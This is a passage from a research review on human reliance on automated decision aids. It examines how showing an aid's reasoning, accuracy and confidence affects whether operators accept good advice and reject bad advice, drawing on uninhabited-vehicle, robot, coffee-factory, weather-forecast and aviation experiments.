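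These figures are hypothetical. They assume that H and CR stay the same when accuracy changes, that checking takes no time or effort, that the two kinds of mistake are equally serious, and that there are only two options. Chen and colleagues sorted the operator's decisions into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, but also included a case in which the operator rejects wrong advice and chooses another wrong answer. Where that can happen, only rejections that lead to the right answer count towards CR, and the break-even point falls.

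If acting on wrong advice is ten times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the break-even odds for A rise from 6 to 60, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 98%. This is why checking a very accurate aid can still make sense in aviation or medicine.

A could also become more reluctant to reject advice as the aid improved. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, an operator who sets the threshold perfectly never does worse than one who accepts all advice, but the gain soon becomes tiny as the aid improves. With A's sensitivity and an aid that is 95% accurate, the gain is about 7 extra correct decisions in 10,000.

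When an aid is right 95% of the time, a transparent display must therefore expose its errors without making operators doubt much of its good advice. Correct recommendations outnumber errors 19 to 1, so an operator who catches 80% of the errors but also rejects about 4% of the good advice does no better than one who accepts every recommendation. A display that leads operators to reject more good advice than that would do more harm than good.

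Some errors will not show up in any display. If two people have the same record and only one is arrested again, a model that gives both the same prediction will be wrong about one of them, however sound its reasoning. An operator who reads the model can catch a mistyped age or a missing consideration, but cannot tell which of these two predictions will be wrong. On the noisy problems where interpretable models match opaque ones, this limits how many errors inspection can catch, unless the operator knows something relevant that is not in the data.

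### When people look

The calculation leaves out the time and attention it takes to read a display. If each check takes ten seconds, A needs 20 checks, or a little over three minutes, to gain one correct decision with an aid that is right 75% of the time. With an aid that is right 85% of the time, the same gain takes 300 checks, or 50 minutes, which most operators could put to better use.

Operators seldom work this out, but they may behave roughly as if they had. Lee and See discuss an account from Moray in which people monitor automation about as often as the burden of monitoring and the probability of failure warrant. People who do this will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove carelessness. Experiments fit this account fairly well. People whose only task was to monitor automation detected almost all its failures, while those with several other tasks and highly reliable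 automation missed more, as did experienced pilots.

On this account, people are likely to inspect a display less as the aid becomes more accurate, so the correct rejection rate will probably fall. Operators with a strong aid may not read a display that would help them catch errors in a weak one, and an experiment that forces people to look at the display will overstate its value.

People also act on how accurate they expect an aid to be, which may differ from how accurate it is. An operator who overrates the aid will check it too rarely, and so will see few of the errors that might correct that impression. Lee and See describe such a loop, in which trust reduces monitoring and then continues to grow despite occasional faults.

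A trusting disposition differs from this loop. In one study that Lee and See cite, participants used an automated system with constant reliability. Those whose questionnaire answers suggested a general tendency towards complacency detected 53% of its failures, while those with a low tendency detected 19%.

Designers can respond by making inspection easier, which is the purpose of the icons on the robotic mule's display. They can also help operators choose when to inspect. Suppose an aid labels half its recommendations "highly confident" and half "somewhat confident", and is right in 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. Operator A, checking all 100 recommendations, makes 80 correct decisions. If A accepts the 50 "highly confident" recommendations unread and checks only the rest, A makes 81 correct decisions with half the effort. This assumes that A's hit rate and correct rejection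 rate are the same in both groups. Under that assumption, confidence information and reasoning are more useful together than either is alone, because the operator can use the first to choose which recommendations to check and the second to find any errors in them.

### Rules for different audiences

Skraaning and colleagues name two requirements for running a highly automated plant safely. Comprehensibility means that operators can understand and predict the automation well enough to rely on it appropriately. Traceability means that the plant's owners and the regulator can establish how and why a failure happened, so that they can prevent another. An operator with ten seconds to decide could not use the full log of every calculation that would satisfy investigators.

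The IEEE Standards Association, part of an international body of engineers, used this difference as the basis for a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The project grew out of an initiative on the ethics of such systems that the association launched in 2016. According to Skraaning and colleagues, who described the draft (P7001) in 2020, its working group distinguished five audiences: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers or expert witnesses, and the general public.

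For each audience, the working group was defining levels of transparency that an assessor could measure and test, from a minimum up to the highest achievable. A system could then rate high for investigators and low for users, or the reverse. Designers could use the levels to assess and improve their own systems. The levels measure what a system makes available, but a separate test with real operators is needed to find out whether this leads them to accept more good advice and reject more bad advice.

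Nuclear regulators had less guidance. Skraaning and colleagues found none on when automation should be open to its operators and when it should run unseen. It was also unclear how a regulator could verify that a developer had followed a chosen approach, or what evidence would show that a crew understood enough. The researchers knew of no substitute for testing each design in realistic conditions with the people who would use it.

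## Laboratory experiments that vary how much of the aid's reasoning is shown

The most direct way to test transparency is to keep an aid's accuracy fixed and vary how much of its reasoning the operator can see. Much of this work comes from two groups, one at the University of Central Florida and the US Army Research Laboratory, the other at the University of Western Australia. Both use military tasks in which one person directs uninhabited vehicles using an aid's advice. In most of their experiments, seeing the reasoning helped people accept good advice, but results differ on whether it helped them reject bad advice.

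### The uninhabited-vehicle task

The Western Australian group built the Recommender, the aid that proposes one of two vehicles for a mission. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes the task. A map shows the search area, two vehicles and the route each would take. Each vehicle has a score for travel time, detectability and fuel use, and lower is better on all three. A separate window gives the weight of each score for the mission, such as 80%, 10% and 10%. Yellow symbols mark four conditions, such as rain, and show which score each one affects and by how much. A condition counts only if it lies on a vehicle's route. The participant usually has about half a minute to accept the Recommender's Plan A or choose Plan B.

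The low-transparency screen adds a table of the weights, with taller rows for larger weights, to show the Recommender's goals. The high-transparency screen also marks the vehicle the Recommender rates better on each score and adds a bar chart for each score. A symbol above a bar means the Recommender factored in that condition. The number above the symbol shows how much the condition added or subtracted, and the bar shows the result.

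Suppose fuel carries 80% of the weight. The first vehicle needs 50 units and the second needs 60, but a storm on the first vehicle's route adds 20, bringing its total to 70. The second vehicle is therefore the better choice. If the Recommender leaves out the storm, it will recommend the first. A participant with the low-transparency screen sees a tall row for fuel and the label "Plan A". The high-transparency screen also shows a bar of 50 with no storm symbol above it, while the map still shows the storm. The Recommender can also include the storm but get its effect wrong, for example by adding 5 units instead of 20.

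In about one in ten of its correct recommendations, the Recommender makes an error too small to change the answer. Participants therefore have to work out whether an error matters, rather than reject Plan A whenever the chart and the map disagree. They could solve every mission without the chart, because the map and the weights contain all the information needed, but the chart can save them work or show them where to look. Every error that matters is visible on the chart, so the task is a favourable test of transparency.

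Most participants are undergraduates who receive course credit and a small cash bonus for good performance. A session lasts two to two and a half hours, including training and 20 practice missions without the aid. Participants usually have nothing else to do during a mission, whereas people who manage such vehicles in the field handle more complex information and several tasks at once.

### Gains on both good and bad advice

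Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) found the clearest benefit from transparency in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants completed three blocks of eight missions, each block with a different level of transparency. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second-choice plan, and the first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions in each block.

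At the lowest level, participants saw only the plan. The middle level added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, in a text box and a wheel-shaped diagram. The highest level added information about uncertainty, using faded symbols and notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". The acceptance and rejection rates below come from Bhaskara's review, and the other figures are calculated from them. The values of d′ and c are approximate because they are based on group averages.

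| | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted (hit rate) | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Bad advice rejected (correct rejection rate) | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Correct decisions overall | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| d′ | 0.83 | 1.57 | 2.10 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.34 | −0.17 |

Adding reasons raised the hit rate and the correct rejection rate by about the same amount. Adding uncertainty information raised the correct rejection rate by another 14 points but hardly changed the hit rate. Participants took no longer to decide at the higher levels of transparency and did not report a higher workload.

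The last column does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because it also includes the uncertainty notes. The information the agent displayed was always accurate, and its plans failed because it lacked information that participants received in messages, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report. A participant who saw that a plan depended on speed, and had read that the commander now cared more about coverage, could spot the conflict. In the Western Australian task, the chart contains the error, so participants have to check the aid's work, which may be harder than adding a fact the aid lacks.

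In a follow-up that Bhaskara describes, Stowers and colleagues added predictions of each plan's success to the reasons shown, then also displayed uncertainty. The fullest display had the highest hit rate and the lowest usability ratings, but the researchers did not report whether these differences were statistically reliable.

### Gains on good advice alone

In 2021, Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues published an experiment in which participants managed several uninhabited vehicles with the help of an automated aid. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that participants who saw more of the aid's reasoning agreed with it more often, rejected less of its bad advice and were worse at telling good advice from bad.

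Most Western Australian results fall between this one and Mercado's. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that 131 students had higher hit rates and higher sensitivity with the high-transparency screen, but the same correct rejection rate. Gegoff and colleagues, who also varied the Recommender's accuracy, found hit rates of 94% with more of the calculation on screen and 88% with less, and again no overall change in correct rejections. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined six of the group's experiments, the gain in sensitivity came from higher hit rates, and participants became more inclined to agree with the aid.

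Higher sensitivity and more bias are largely two descriptions of the same change here, because a higher hit rate with an unchanged correct rejection rate raises d′ and makes c more negative. Participants who had become less critical would have accepted more bad advice as well as more good advice. On average, these participants accepted more good advice but no more bad advice, which suggests that the chart helped them confirm correct recommendations. Confirming may be easier than catching an error, because noticing that a storm symbol is missing means comparing the chart with the map.

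The first of the two experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* had 73 participants and an aid that was right on 80% of missions. The high-transparency screen raised the hit rate from 88% to 92%, or about three more correct decisions per 100 missions. The correct rejection rate would have to fall by 16 points to cancel that gain. But if accepting bad advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting good advice, a fall of 1.6 points would cancel it.

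These participants were less ready to agree with the aid than was optimal. Their c was −0.30 with the low-transparency screen and −0.48 with the high-transparency screen. When an aid is right 80% of the time and d′ is between 1.5 and 2.5, the c that produces the most correct decisions is between −0.55 and −0.92. The high-transparency screen moved participants towards that range but not into it.

The experiment could easily have missed a small drop in correct rejections. Each participant saw about 40 good recommendations with each fixed screen but only about 10 bad ones, so the correct rejection rate is a much rougher estimate than the hit rate. The correct rejection rate was lowest with the high-transparency screen, but the difference could have been due to chance. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* provides stronger evidence of no change, because each of its 131 students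 saw 25 bad recommendations per screen.

### Decision risk and time pressure

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) used money to make some vehicle assignments riskier than others. Participants could check the aid's advice with a calculator, but each check cost them part of their earnings. On high-risk missions, they checked more often, rejected more of the bad advice, and reported a heavier workload.

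Greater transparency did not make decisions more accurate, but it led participants to use the calculator less and removed the extra time they otherwise spent on high-risk decisions. Loft and colleagues count both effects as benefits, which is reasonable in their task, since participants saved time and money without making more mistakes. The same savings could be dangerous in other tasks. A display of the aid's reasoning comes from the same system as the advice, so an operator who reads it instead of making an independent check, as the calculator allows, may miss errors that the display doesn't reveal.

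In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. The shorter limit made their use of the aid less accurate and raised their workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy, mainly through better hit rates, and raised trust, but it did not offset the effects of the shorter limit. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process even a highly transparent display. In 2023, the group had similarly found that transparency did not offset the negative effects of giving participants a second task to do by hand.

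These results are evidence against using a transparent display to relieve an overloaded operator. The display can still be worth having under pressure, but reading it takes time and attention that the operator is short of.

### When added information encouraged complacency

In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) tested whether people accept bad advice because they have stopped checking it. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment while watching for threats and handling messages from their commander. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes, some of which were wrong.

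Participants in one group saw only the suggestion, such as "Change to convoy path recommended". A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third saw the suggestion, the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour. The age was accurate and relevant but ambiguous, because fog can lift within an hour or last all day, and participants had no rule for deciding which reports were too old.

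In Wright's first experiment, participants had information about the convoy's current route but none about the alternative. Those who saw the aid's reason for a suggestion accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw only the suggestion. Most of this improvement disappeared when the aid also showed the report's age. Bhaskara's breakdown of the convoy results that Wright and colleagues published in 2016 shows the same pattern. It also shows that the three groups rejected about the same amount of good advice. The benefit therefore came from rejecting bad advice, the opposite of the usual Western Australian result.

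Trust ratings did not match performance. The group that saw only the reason accepted bad advice least often but gave the lowest ratings, while the group that also saw the report's age gave the highest. A designer who chose among the three displays by trust ratings would have picked one that led people to accept more bad advice than the reason alone did.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Seeing the agent's reason now made little difference to complacency, presumably because they could compare the routes themselves. Adding the report's age still led to worse performance and quicker decisions. They also rejected more suggestions, regardless of how much of the agent's reasoning they saw.

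Wright's two experiments suggest one reason why the Western Australian charts had only a small effect on correct rejections. As in Wright's second experiment, the map in that task already shows every condition on both routes, so someone willing to check can find an error without the chart. Showing the aid's reasoning should help more when operators know little about the situation, but they then also have less information to check it against.

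Bhaskara's review includes two other cases in which the fullest display was not the best. Selkowitz and colleagues tested people's understanding of the Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated robotic mule. Participants understood its reasons and predicted its next state best when the display included expected outcomes. When the display also showed uncertainty, their scores were no longer reliably better than with simpler displays. In a route-planning experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants who saw the agent's reasons used less fuel than those who saw only basic information, but those who also saw predictions used more than those who saw the reasons alone.

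However, information about uncertainty helped Mercado's participants reject bad advice, even though a note about fog is hardly more precise than the age of a report. The note may have helped because it explicitly casts doubt on the plan, while a report's age leaves the operator to decide whether there is anything to doubt. No experiment described here compared the two kinds of addition, so this remains a guess. In any case, the amount of information on the screen is a poor predictor of whether people will use the advice well.

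### Prompts to check and freedom to choose

If people miss errors because they don't study the chart, a prompt to study it might help. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), another Western Australian experiment, tested this by giving some participants feedback on their trust. When their trust was inappropriate, they got a message asking them to take their time and check the display carefully. All participants used both the low- and high-transparency screens.

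Higher transparency again improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust. The feedback neither improved accuracy nor increased the benefit of transparency. Like an overall error rate, advice of this kind does not show people which recommendations are wrong.

Tatasciore and colleagues let participants decide when to see the chart, reasoning that people who asked for it would read it more thoroughly. In their first experiment, participants looked at the mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty, and then chose the low- or high-transparency screen. In the second, which had 88 participants, the low-transparency screen appeared by default, and participants could click to see the rest.

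Participants chose the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it was free and appeared immediately. In the second experiment, nearly a quarter of participants never opened it. Participants chose it more often for missions they rated as harder, so they had some sense of when they needed help. But they chose it about equally often on low-risk and high-risk missions (37% and 40%), even though a mistake on a high-risk mission cost them more money.

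Letting participants choose whether to open the chart did not improve accuracy over showing either screen all the time. Participants in the first experiment also found choosing more work, perhaps because it added a decision each time. People tended to open the chart on harder missions, so the data can't show whether opening it helped. Still, if designers hide an aid's reasoning behind a button, many operators will probably not open it.

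### The chart without a recommendation

In the experiments so far, participants saw the aid's reasoning together with its recommendation. Some researchers argue that the recommendation discourages thought, and that people would study the reasoning more closely if they had to reach their own decision. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students, who each completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without.

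One group had no charts, a second had charts showing only each vehicle's final score, and a third had charts that also showed how the system had reached those scores. When recommendations were present, they were right on 82.5% of missions. After each choice, participants with charts had three seconds to say whether the information in the charts was accurate.

Participants chose the better vehicle on 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without. With recommendations, participants who also had charts were right 91% of the time, about four or five points better than those without charts. Without recommendations, participants who had charts were right 86% of the time, no better than those without charts. The researchers had predicted the opposite. This contrast is weak evidence, however, because a direct test found no reliable difference between the charts' benefit with recommendations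 and their benefit without them.

Students examined the charts slightly better when they had to decide for themselves, correctly judging whether the information was accurate on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference was statistically reliable but too small to matter much. The high scores show that students could usually find a fault in the charts when they knew they would be asked about it. Operators at work are seldom asked, so they may not look as closely.

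In practice missions without the aid, the students were right 86% of the time, already more often than the Recommender. With its advice and the charts, they were right 91% of the time, so the combination was more accurate than either the students or the Recommender alone.

The group that saw only final scores took 19.9 seconds on average to make a correct decision, compared with 15.7 seconds for the group that saw the full calculation and 14.2 seconds for the group that had no charts. The final-score group also reported a heavier workload than the full-calculation group and trusted the system less. To check a final score, a person has to redo the sum, whereas someone who can see each condition and its effect can compare them with the map. The researchers think the full charts were quick to read because they used simple symbols. Some earlier vehicle studies used complicated diagrams or blocks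 of text, so displays with nominally the same content may have taken quite different amounts of effort to read.

### Practice and feedback

Participants were still learning to read the charts when the experiments ended. The second experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* divided 150 missions into three blocks, and different participants used the screens in different orders. In the first block, the high-transparency screen made no difference to accuracy or speed. In the last block, participants with the high-transparency screen accepted more good advice, told good advice from bad more reliably and decided faster than those with the low-transparency screen. Across all three blocks, the improvement in telling good advice from bad fell just short of statistical significance.

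An experiment that tests each display for only 50 missions may therefore underestimate what people could do with more practice. Mixing the displays can also interfere with learning. In the group's first experiment, participants switched between low and high transparency from one mission to the next and saw the conditions before the advice appeared. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that one or both of these features explain why sensitivity did not improve.

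On the other hand, participants got feedback that few operators get. After every mission, the screen showed whether the Recommender and their own choice had been correct. An operator who learns the outcome days later, or never, would take much longer to discover which kinds of error the aid makes. Operators may also check less after months of good advice, and a two-and-a-half-hour session is too short for that habit to form.

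## Laboratory experiments that separate accuracy from transparency

Most of the experiments described so far kept the aid's accuracy constant and changed only the display. Their results may not hold for a much better or much worse aid, since operators who meet few errors have less reason to read a display. Comparing systems already in use does not separate the effects of accuracy and transparency, because the systems often differ in both. Suppose a hospital replaces an opaque aid that is right 70% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time and shows its reasoning. If the doctors' decisions improve, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from seeing the reasoning. Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017), in *On the Dual Nature of Transparency and Reliability*, observed that earlier research on trust had typically confounded accuracy and transparency.

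The remedy is to build four versions of the aid, one for each combination of high or low accuracy with more or less visible reasoning. Researchers can then measure the effect of transparency at each level of accuracy and subtract one from the other:

interaction = (effect of transparency with the weaker aid) − (effect of transparency with the stronger aid)

If the result is zero, the display helps by the same amount regardless of the aid's accuracy. If it is positive, the display helps more with the less accurate aid.

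In an experiment with four equal groups of participants, the estimated interaction between accuracy and transparency has twice the standard error of the average effect of transparency. Detecting an interaction as large as that average effect therefore takes about four times as many participants, so a small experiment that finds no interaction is weak evidence that none exists.

### A weaker and a stronger Recommender

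Gegoff and colleagues tested all four versions of the Recommender on 193 participants, with 48 or 49 in each group. Both displays showed the Recommender's final scores for each vehicle, and the fuller one also showed the adjustments behind them. Participants never learned the exact accuracy, but the instructions described the 65% aid as "only reasonably reliable" and the 90% aid as "highly reliable", though not perfect. Differences in results between the two aids therefore reflect both participants' experience with the aid and the description they had read.

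The display greatly changed hit rates with the weaker aid but barely changed them with the stronger one. These approximate figures are derived from the averages and test statistics in the paper.

| Hit rate | Final scores only | Full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right 65% of the time | 83% | 93% |
| Aid right 90% of the time | 93% | 95% |

Participants who knew that the advice was often wrong, and saw only final scores, often failed to accept correct advice. When shown the full calculation, they did nearly as well as participants who had the more accurate aid. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency protects against the disuse of low-accuracy automation, and they believe their experiment was the first to show this.

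Accepting correct advice did not count as a hit if the participant missed a harmless miscalculation behind it. The fuller display makes such miscalculations easier to see, so some of the improvement may have come from better judgments about the information rather than from accepting more good advice.

The results for bad advice were less encouraging. Participants who saw the full calculation rejected 76% of the less accurate aid's bad recommendations but only 65% of the more accurate aid's. Those who saw only the more accurate aid's final scores rejected 67%, so showing the full calculation did not reduce misuse of that aid.

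This evidence is less certain than the evidence on hits. The stronger aid made an error of any kind on only 12 of its 120 missions, so each participant saw at most 12 bad recommendations. The drop from 76% to 65% was statistically reliable in a planned comparison, but the interaction was not.

A lower correct rejection rate also does not necessarily mean more mistakes. If every faulty mission had included a wrong recommendation, participants with the full calculation would have accepted about 10 bad recommendations from the weaker aid (24% of 42) and about 4 from the stronger one (35% of 12). They were less vigilant with the stronger aid, but they had far fewer bad recommendations to reject.

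Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants examined the fuller display less closely when the aid was highly accurate, as Moray's account of monitoring predicts. Correct decisions were fastest in that group. But the experiment didn't record where people looked, so it can't show which participants ignored the chart and which read it but missed the error. Eye tracking, or a display that people have to uncover piece by piece, could show this.

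Trust varied with the aid's accuracy but not with the display, averaging 3.14 out of 5 for the more accurate aid and 2.30 for the less accurate one. Yet the fuller display, which included extra reasoning, cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and reduced workload. A designer who relied on the trust questionnaire would have missed these benefits.

### Swarms, a robot and a coffee factory

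Three earlier experiments had varied both accuracy and transparency, with mixed results. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) gave participants a simulated swarm of vehicles and an aid that was right 70% or 90% of the time, with or without a transparent display. According to Gegoff and colleagues' summary, higher accuracy led participants to accept more good advice, but also to accept more advice unchecked and to misuse it more. Transparency improved trust and the accuracy of participants' decisions. Accuracy and transparency did not interact on any measure.

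Hussein and colleagues also found that trust based on reliability was associated with fewer correct rejections of the aid's advice, and trust based on transparency with more. These are correlations from an experiment with 32 people, but they suggest that two operators who give an aid the same trust rating may treat its bad advice differently if one bases that trust on reliability and the other on transparency.

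In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) returned to the Autonomous Squad Member, the robotic mule that accompanies an infantry squad. Participants watched the squad cross a simulated training course while they themselves searched for targets. The robot sometimes misread events, but the soldiers always responded to them correctly. The robot's display always showed its actions, reasons and expected outcome, and on some runs also showed the underlying logic.

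Neither the robot's accuracy nor the added logic changed how well participants detected targets, how well they understood the situation, or how heavy they found the workload. But according to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), participants who had seen the robot make a mistake kept rating it as less reliable even when it made no more. Those ratings slowly recovered, but participants' confidence in their own ratings stayed lower for the rest of the experiment than that of people who had never seen an error.

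The added logic raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. Participants did not have to accept or reject the robot's advice, so the experiment measured trust but not reliance. It does not show whether the added logic would have helped anyone catch a mistake.

Kaltenbach and Dolgov found an interaction between reliability and transparency. Their participants ran a simulated coffee factory with automation that was 65% or 95% reliable and a display that showed either one line or several lines about the system. Low reliability reduced trust when the display showed several lines, but not when it showed one. Kaltenbach and Dolgov think this happened because the system's errors were easy to correct and operators with the one-line display understood little of the system's history.

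Chen and colleagues had predicted such a drop in trust, which can be a success for transparency if the system warrants less trust. The evidence is thin, however, because the effect appeared only on the positively worded items of one of the two trust questionnaires.

### Errors from a noisy world and errors from a faulty algorithm

A decision aid can make noise errors and algorithm errors. In a noise error, a snow forecast uses its data correctly but still misses, because the same temperature, humidity and pressure can bring 4 inches of snow on one day and 6 on another. In an algorithm error, the data indicate 6 inches, but a fault in the calculation produces a forecast of 4.

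Let x be the data, f(x) the aid's forecast, g(x) the best forecast that anyone could make from those data, and y the amount of snow that falls. The total error is then

y − f(x) = [g(x) − f(x)] + [y − g(x)]

Here g(x) − f(x) is the algorithm error and y − g(x) is the noise error. An operator who sees the raw data and has some idea of what they imply can notice an algorithm error by comparing that idea with the forecast. The operator cannot detect the noise error from the raw data, because g(x) already reflects all the information in them. Only information from elsewhere could help the operator detect it, such as a phone call from a town the storm has already reached.

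The map and the weights always determine the right answer, so all the Recommender's errors are algorithm errors. Most forecasts about patients, weather or crime also involve a good deal of noise.

Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, ran an experiment on each kind of error. Students read snow forecasts and decided whether to close a school, which was the right decision if at least 6 inches fell. Each student saw ten forecasts from a fictional weather service that gave only the predicted depth and ten from another that also showed raw data. Following either service's forecasts would have led to the right decision 70% of the time for some students and 90% for others.

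The raw data consisted of icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure, coloured red if the condition favoured heavy snow and black if it favoured light snow. A map showed whether the wind would carry the storm to the school. The more of these four signs favoured heavy snow, the more snow the data represented.

In the experiment on noise errors, which had 208 participants, the raw data always matched the forecast. In the experiment on algorithm errors, which had 163, the raw data matched the amount of snow that eventually fell. If a service forecast 4 inches and 6 fell, the icons showing the raw data represented 4 inches in the noise experiment and 6 in the algorithm experiment. A careful reader could therefore have anticipated the error only in the algorithm experiment.

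| Effect of adding raw data | Noise errors | Algorithm errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in each forecast | higher | higher |
| Trust in the service after ten forecasts | no reliable change | higher |
| Following the forecast | no reliable change | less often |
| Correct decisions | fewer | no reliable change |

When errors came from noise, the icons gave participants no good reason to overrule a forecast, and participants who saw them made worse decisions. They still trusted each forecast more when it came with the icons. Jacovi and colleagues would call this extra trust unwarranted, because agreement between the icons and the forecast did not indicate whether the forecast would be right.

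When errors came from the algorithm, participants who saw the icons overruled the forecast more often but made no more correct decisions. They doubted good forecasts along with bad ones, probably because few of them could read the icons as Short had intended. Nobody had told them how many inches each number of signs stood for, and the scheme was ambiguous around the closing threshold. Two signs of heavy snow meant 4 to 6 inches, which includes both days when the school should open and days when it should close. Several participants said the display was confusing.

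Other features of the design limit what these experiments can establish. A service that was right 90% of the time made one consequential error in its ten forecasts, so participants had only one chance to catch an error. Each service also had its own fixed list of forecasts, so the conditions with and without raw data differed in more than the icons. Short compared the two experiments directly and found no reliable difference in how often participants followed forecasts or made correct decisions. The logical distinction between the two kinds of error does not depend on these results, but a proper test of it would need participants who know what the data mean.

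Most participants still preferred the service that displayed the raw data (78% in the noise experiment and 84% in the algorithm experiment). More than half in each experiment also believed that this service had been more accurate, although the two were equally accurate.

Short's participants followed the 90% services about 90% of the time and the 70% services 82% to 85% of the time. Short regards the first figure as close to ideal and the second as too high, on the principle that people should depend on an aid in proportion to its reliability. But someone who can't tell good forecasts from bad ones does best by following all of them. If 90% of forecasts are right, a person who follows a random 90% of them will decide correctly only 82% of the time. This helps explain why participants in both experiments did worse than the 90% services alone.

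However, they trusted and followed a forecast more when it was further from 6 inches. This was sensible because every consequential error involved a forecast of between 4 and 7 inches. The predicted depth therefore worked as a rough confidence rating, with nothing added to the screen.

### Where the two properties interacted

Short expected raw data to narrow the gap in trust between the weaker and stronger services, citing the 2023 Recommender experiment. However, the interaction in that experiment was in hit rates, not trust. Across all the experiments, the interactions show no consistent pattern.

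| Experiment | Accuracy of the system | Interaction with transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues | 65% or 90% | Low accuracy reduced hits less with the fuller display |
| Hussein and colleagues | 70% or 90% | None found |
| Wright and colleagues | 67% or 100% | None found |
| Kaltenbach and Dolgov | 65% or 95% | Low accuracy reduced trust only with the fuller display |
| Short, noise errors | 70% or 90% | Raw data raised trust in each forecast more at 90% |
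| Short, algorithm errors | 70% or 90% | Raw data raised final trust only at 70% |

Showing participants more made their trust depend more on accuracy in the coffee factory and the noise experiment, but made their final trust depend less on it in the algorithm experiment. Participants in the algorithm experiment may have come to trust the icons more and the forecasts less, as Short suggests, and then given the service a single rating that covered both. That would also explain why their trust rose while they followed fewer forecasts.

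The interaction in hit rates is more useful to a designer because it concerns what people did. A plausible explanation is that people doubt more of a weak aid's good advice, so a display has more unnecessary doubt to remove. With a strong aid, hit rates are already near their ceiling.

### Visible reasoning crossed with confidence ratings

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the 2024 experiment with the 75% accurate Recommender, tested whether confidence ratings for individual recommendations helped people use the chart better.

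All 131 participants completed 100 missions with the low-transparency screen and 100 with the high-transparency screen. For 67 of them, every recommendation was labeled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The other 64 saw no labels. About 90% of the "highly confident" recommendations and 60% of the "somewhat confident" ones were correct.

The researchers expected the label "somewhat confident" to prompt participants to study the reasoning, which would help them more when the screen showed the whole calculation. The chart might also keep people from accepting a "highly confident" recommendation that was wrong.

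The high-transparency screen raised hit rates and d′ but not correct rejections, and made participants more inclined to agree with the aid. It also sped up correct decisions, reduced workload, and slightly raised ratings for trust and usability. The gain in d′ was similar with and without labels.

Overall, participants who saw the labels were no better at telling good advice from bad, no faster and no more trusting than those who didn't. The labels also didn't make the chart more useful. If anything, the chart's effect on hit rates was slightly smaller when labels were present, though this difference was only borderline statistically significant.

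Participants did respond to the labels. When the Recommender was only "somewhat confident", they rejected more of its advice, both good and bad, took longer to decide and reported a heavier workload. Their response bias shifted substantially, but their sensitivity (d′) did not change reliably. The two labels appeared about equally often, so the extra caution under one cancelled out the extra acceptance under the other.

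This result is less surprising given that the labels could help only participants who were already weighing evidence of their own. Even a "somewhat confident" recommendation was more likely right than wrong, so a person with no other information should have accepted it. Participants with their own evidence could use the labels to judge how strong their doubts had to be before acting on them.

### When low confidence means "probably wrong"

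McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, obtained a much better result with confidence information. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

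Pilots with the updated display had fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working, and they estimated the network's accuracy more precisely.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that the network was right 89% of the time when its confidence was labelled high and only 25% of the time when it was labelled low. Because low-confidence advice was usually wrong, a pilot could do well by rejecting it, and some pilots reported using this strategy.

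A calculation shows how much the difference matters. Assume there are two options, high and low confidence are equally common, and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. One operator can judge the advice only by the labels. Another has a d′ of 2 and always sets the best threshold given what they know.

| Correct decisions per 100 | Labels mean 90% and 60% | Labels mean 89% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
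| No independent judgment, no labels | 75 | 57 |
| No independent judgment, with labels | 75 | 82 |
| d′ of 2, no labels | 87 | 84 |
| d′ of 2, with labels | 89 | 90 |

With labels like the Recommender's, the operator who has no independent judgment gains nothing, because accepting everything is still the best policy. The operator with a d′ of 2 gains about 1.5 correct decisions per 100, and only by adjusting the threshold perfectly. An experiment that compares two groups of about 65 people could easily miss such a small gain. With labels like those in the icing simulator, the first operator gains 25 correct decisions per 100 and the second gains about 5.5.

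The pilots' strategy of rejecting all low-confidence advice meant also rejecting the quarter of it that was right. A chart of the aid's reasoning could in principle help an operator identify some of that correct advice. Neither experiment tested this, because the icing study did not vary how much reasoning the pilots saw and the Recommender was never more likely to be wrong than right.

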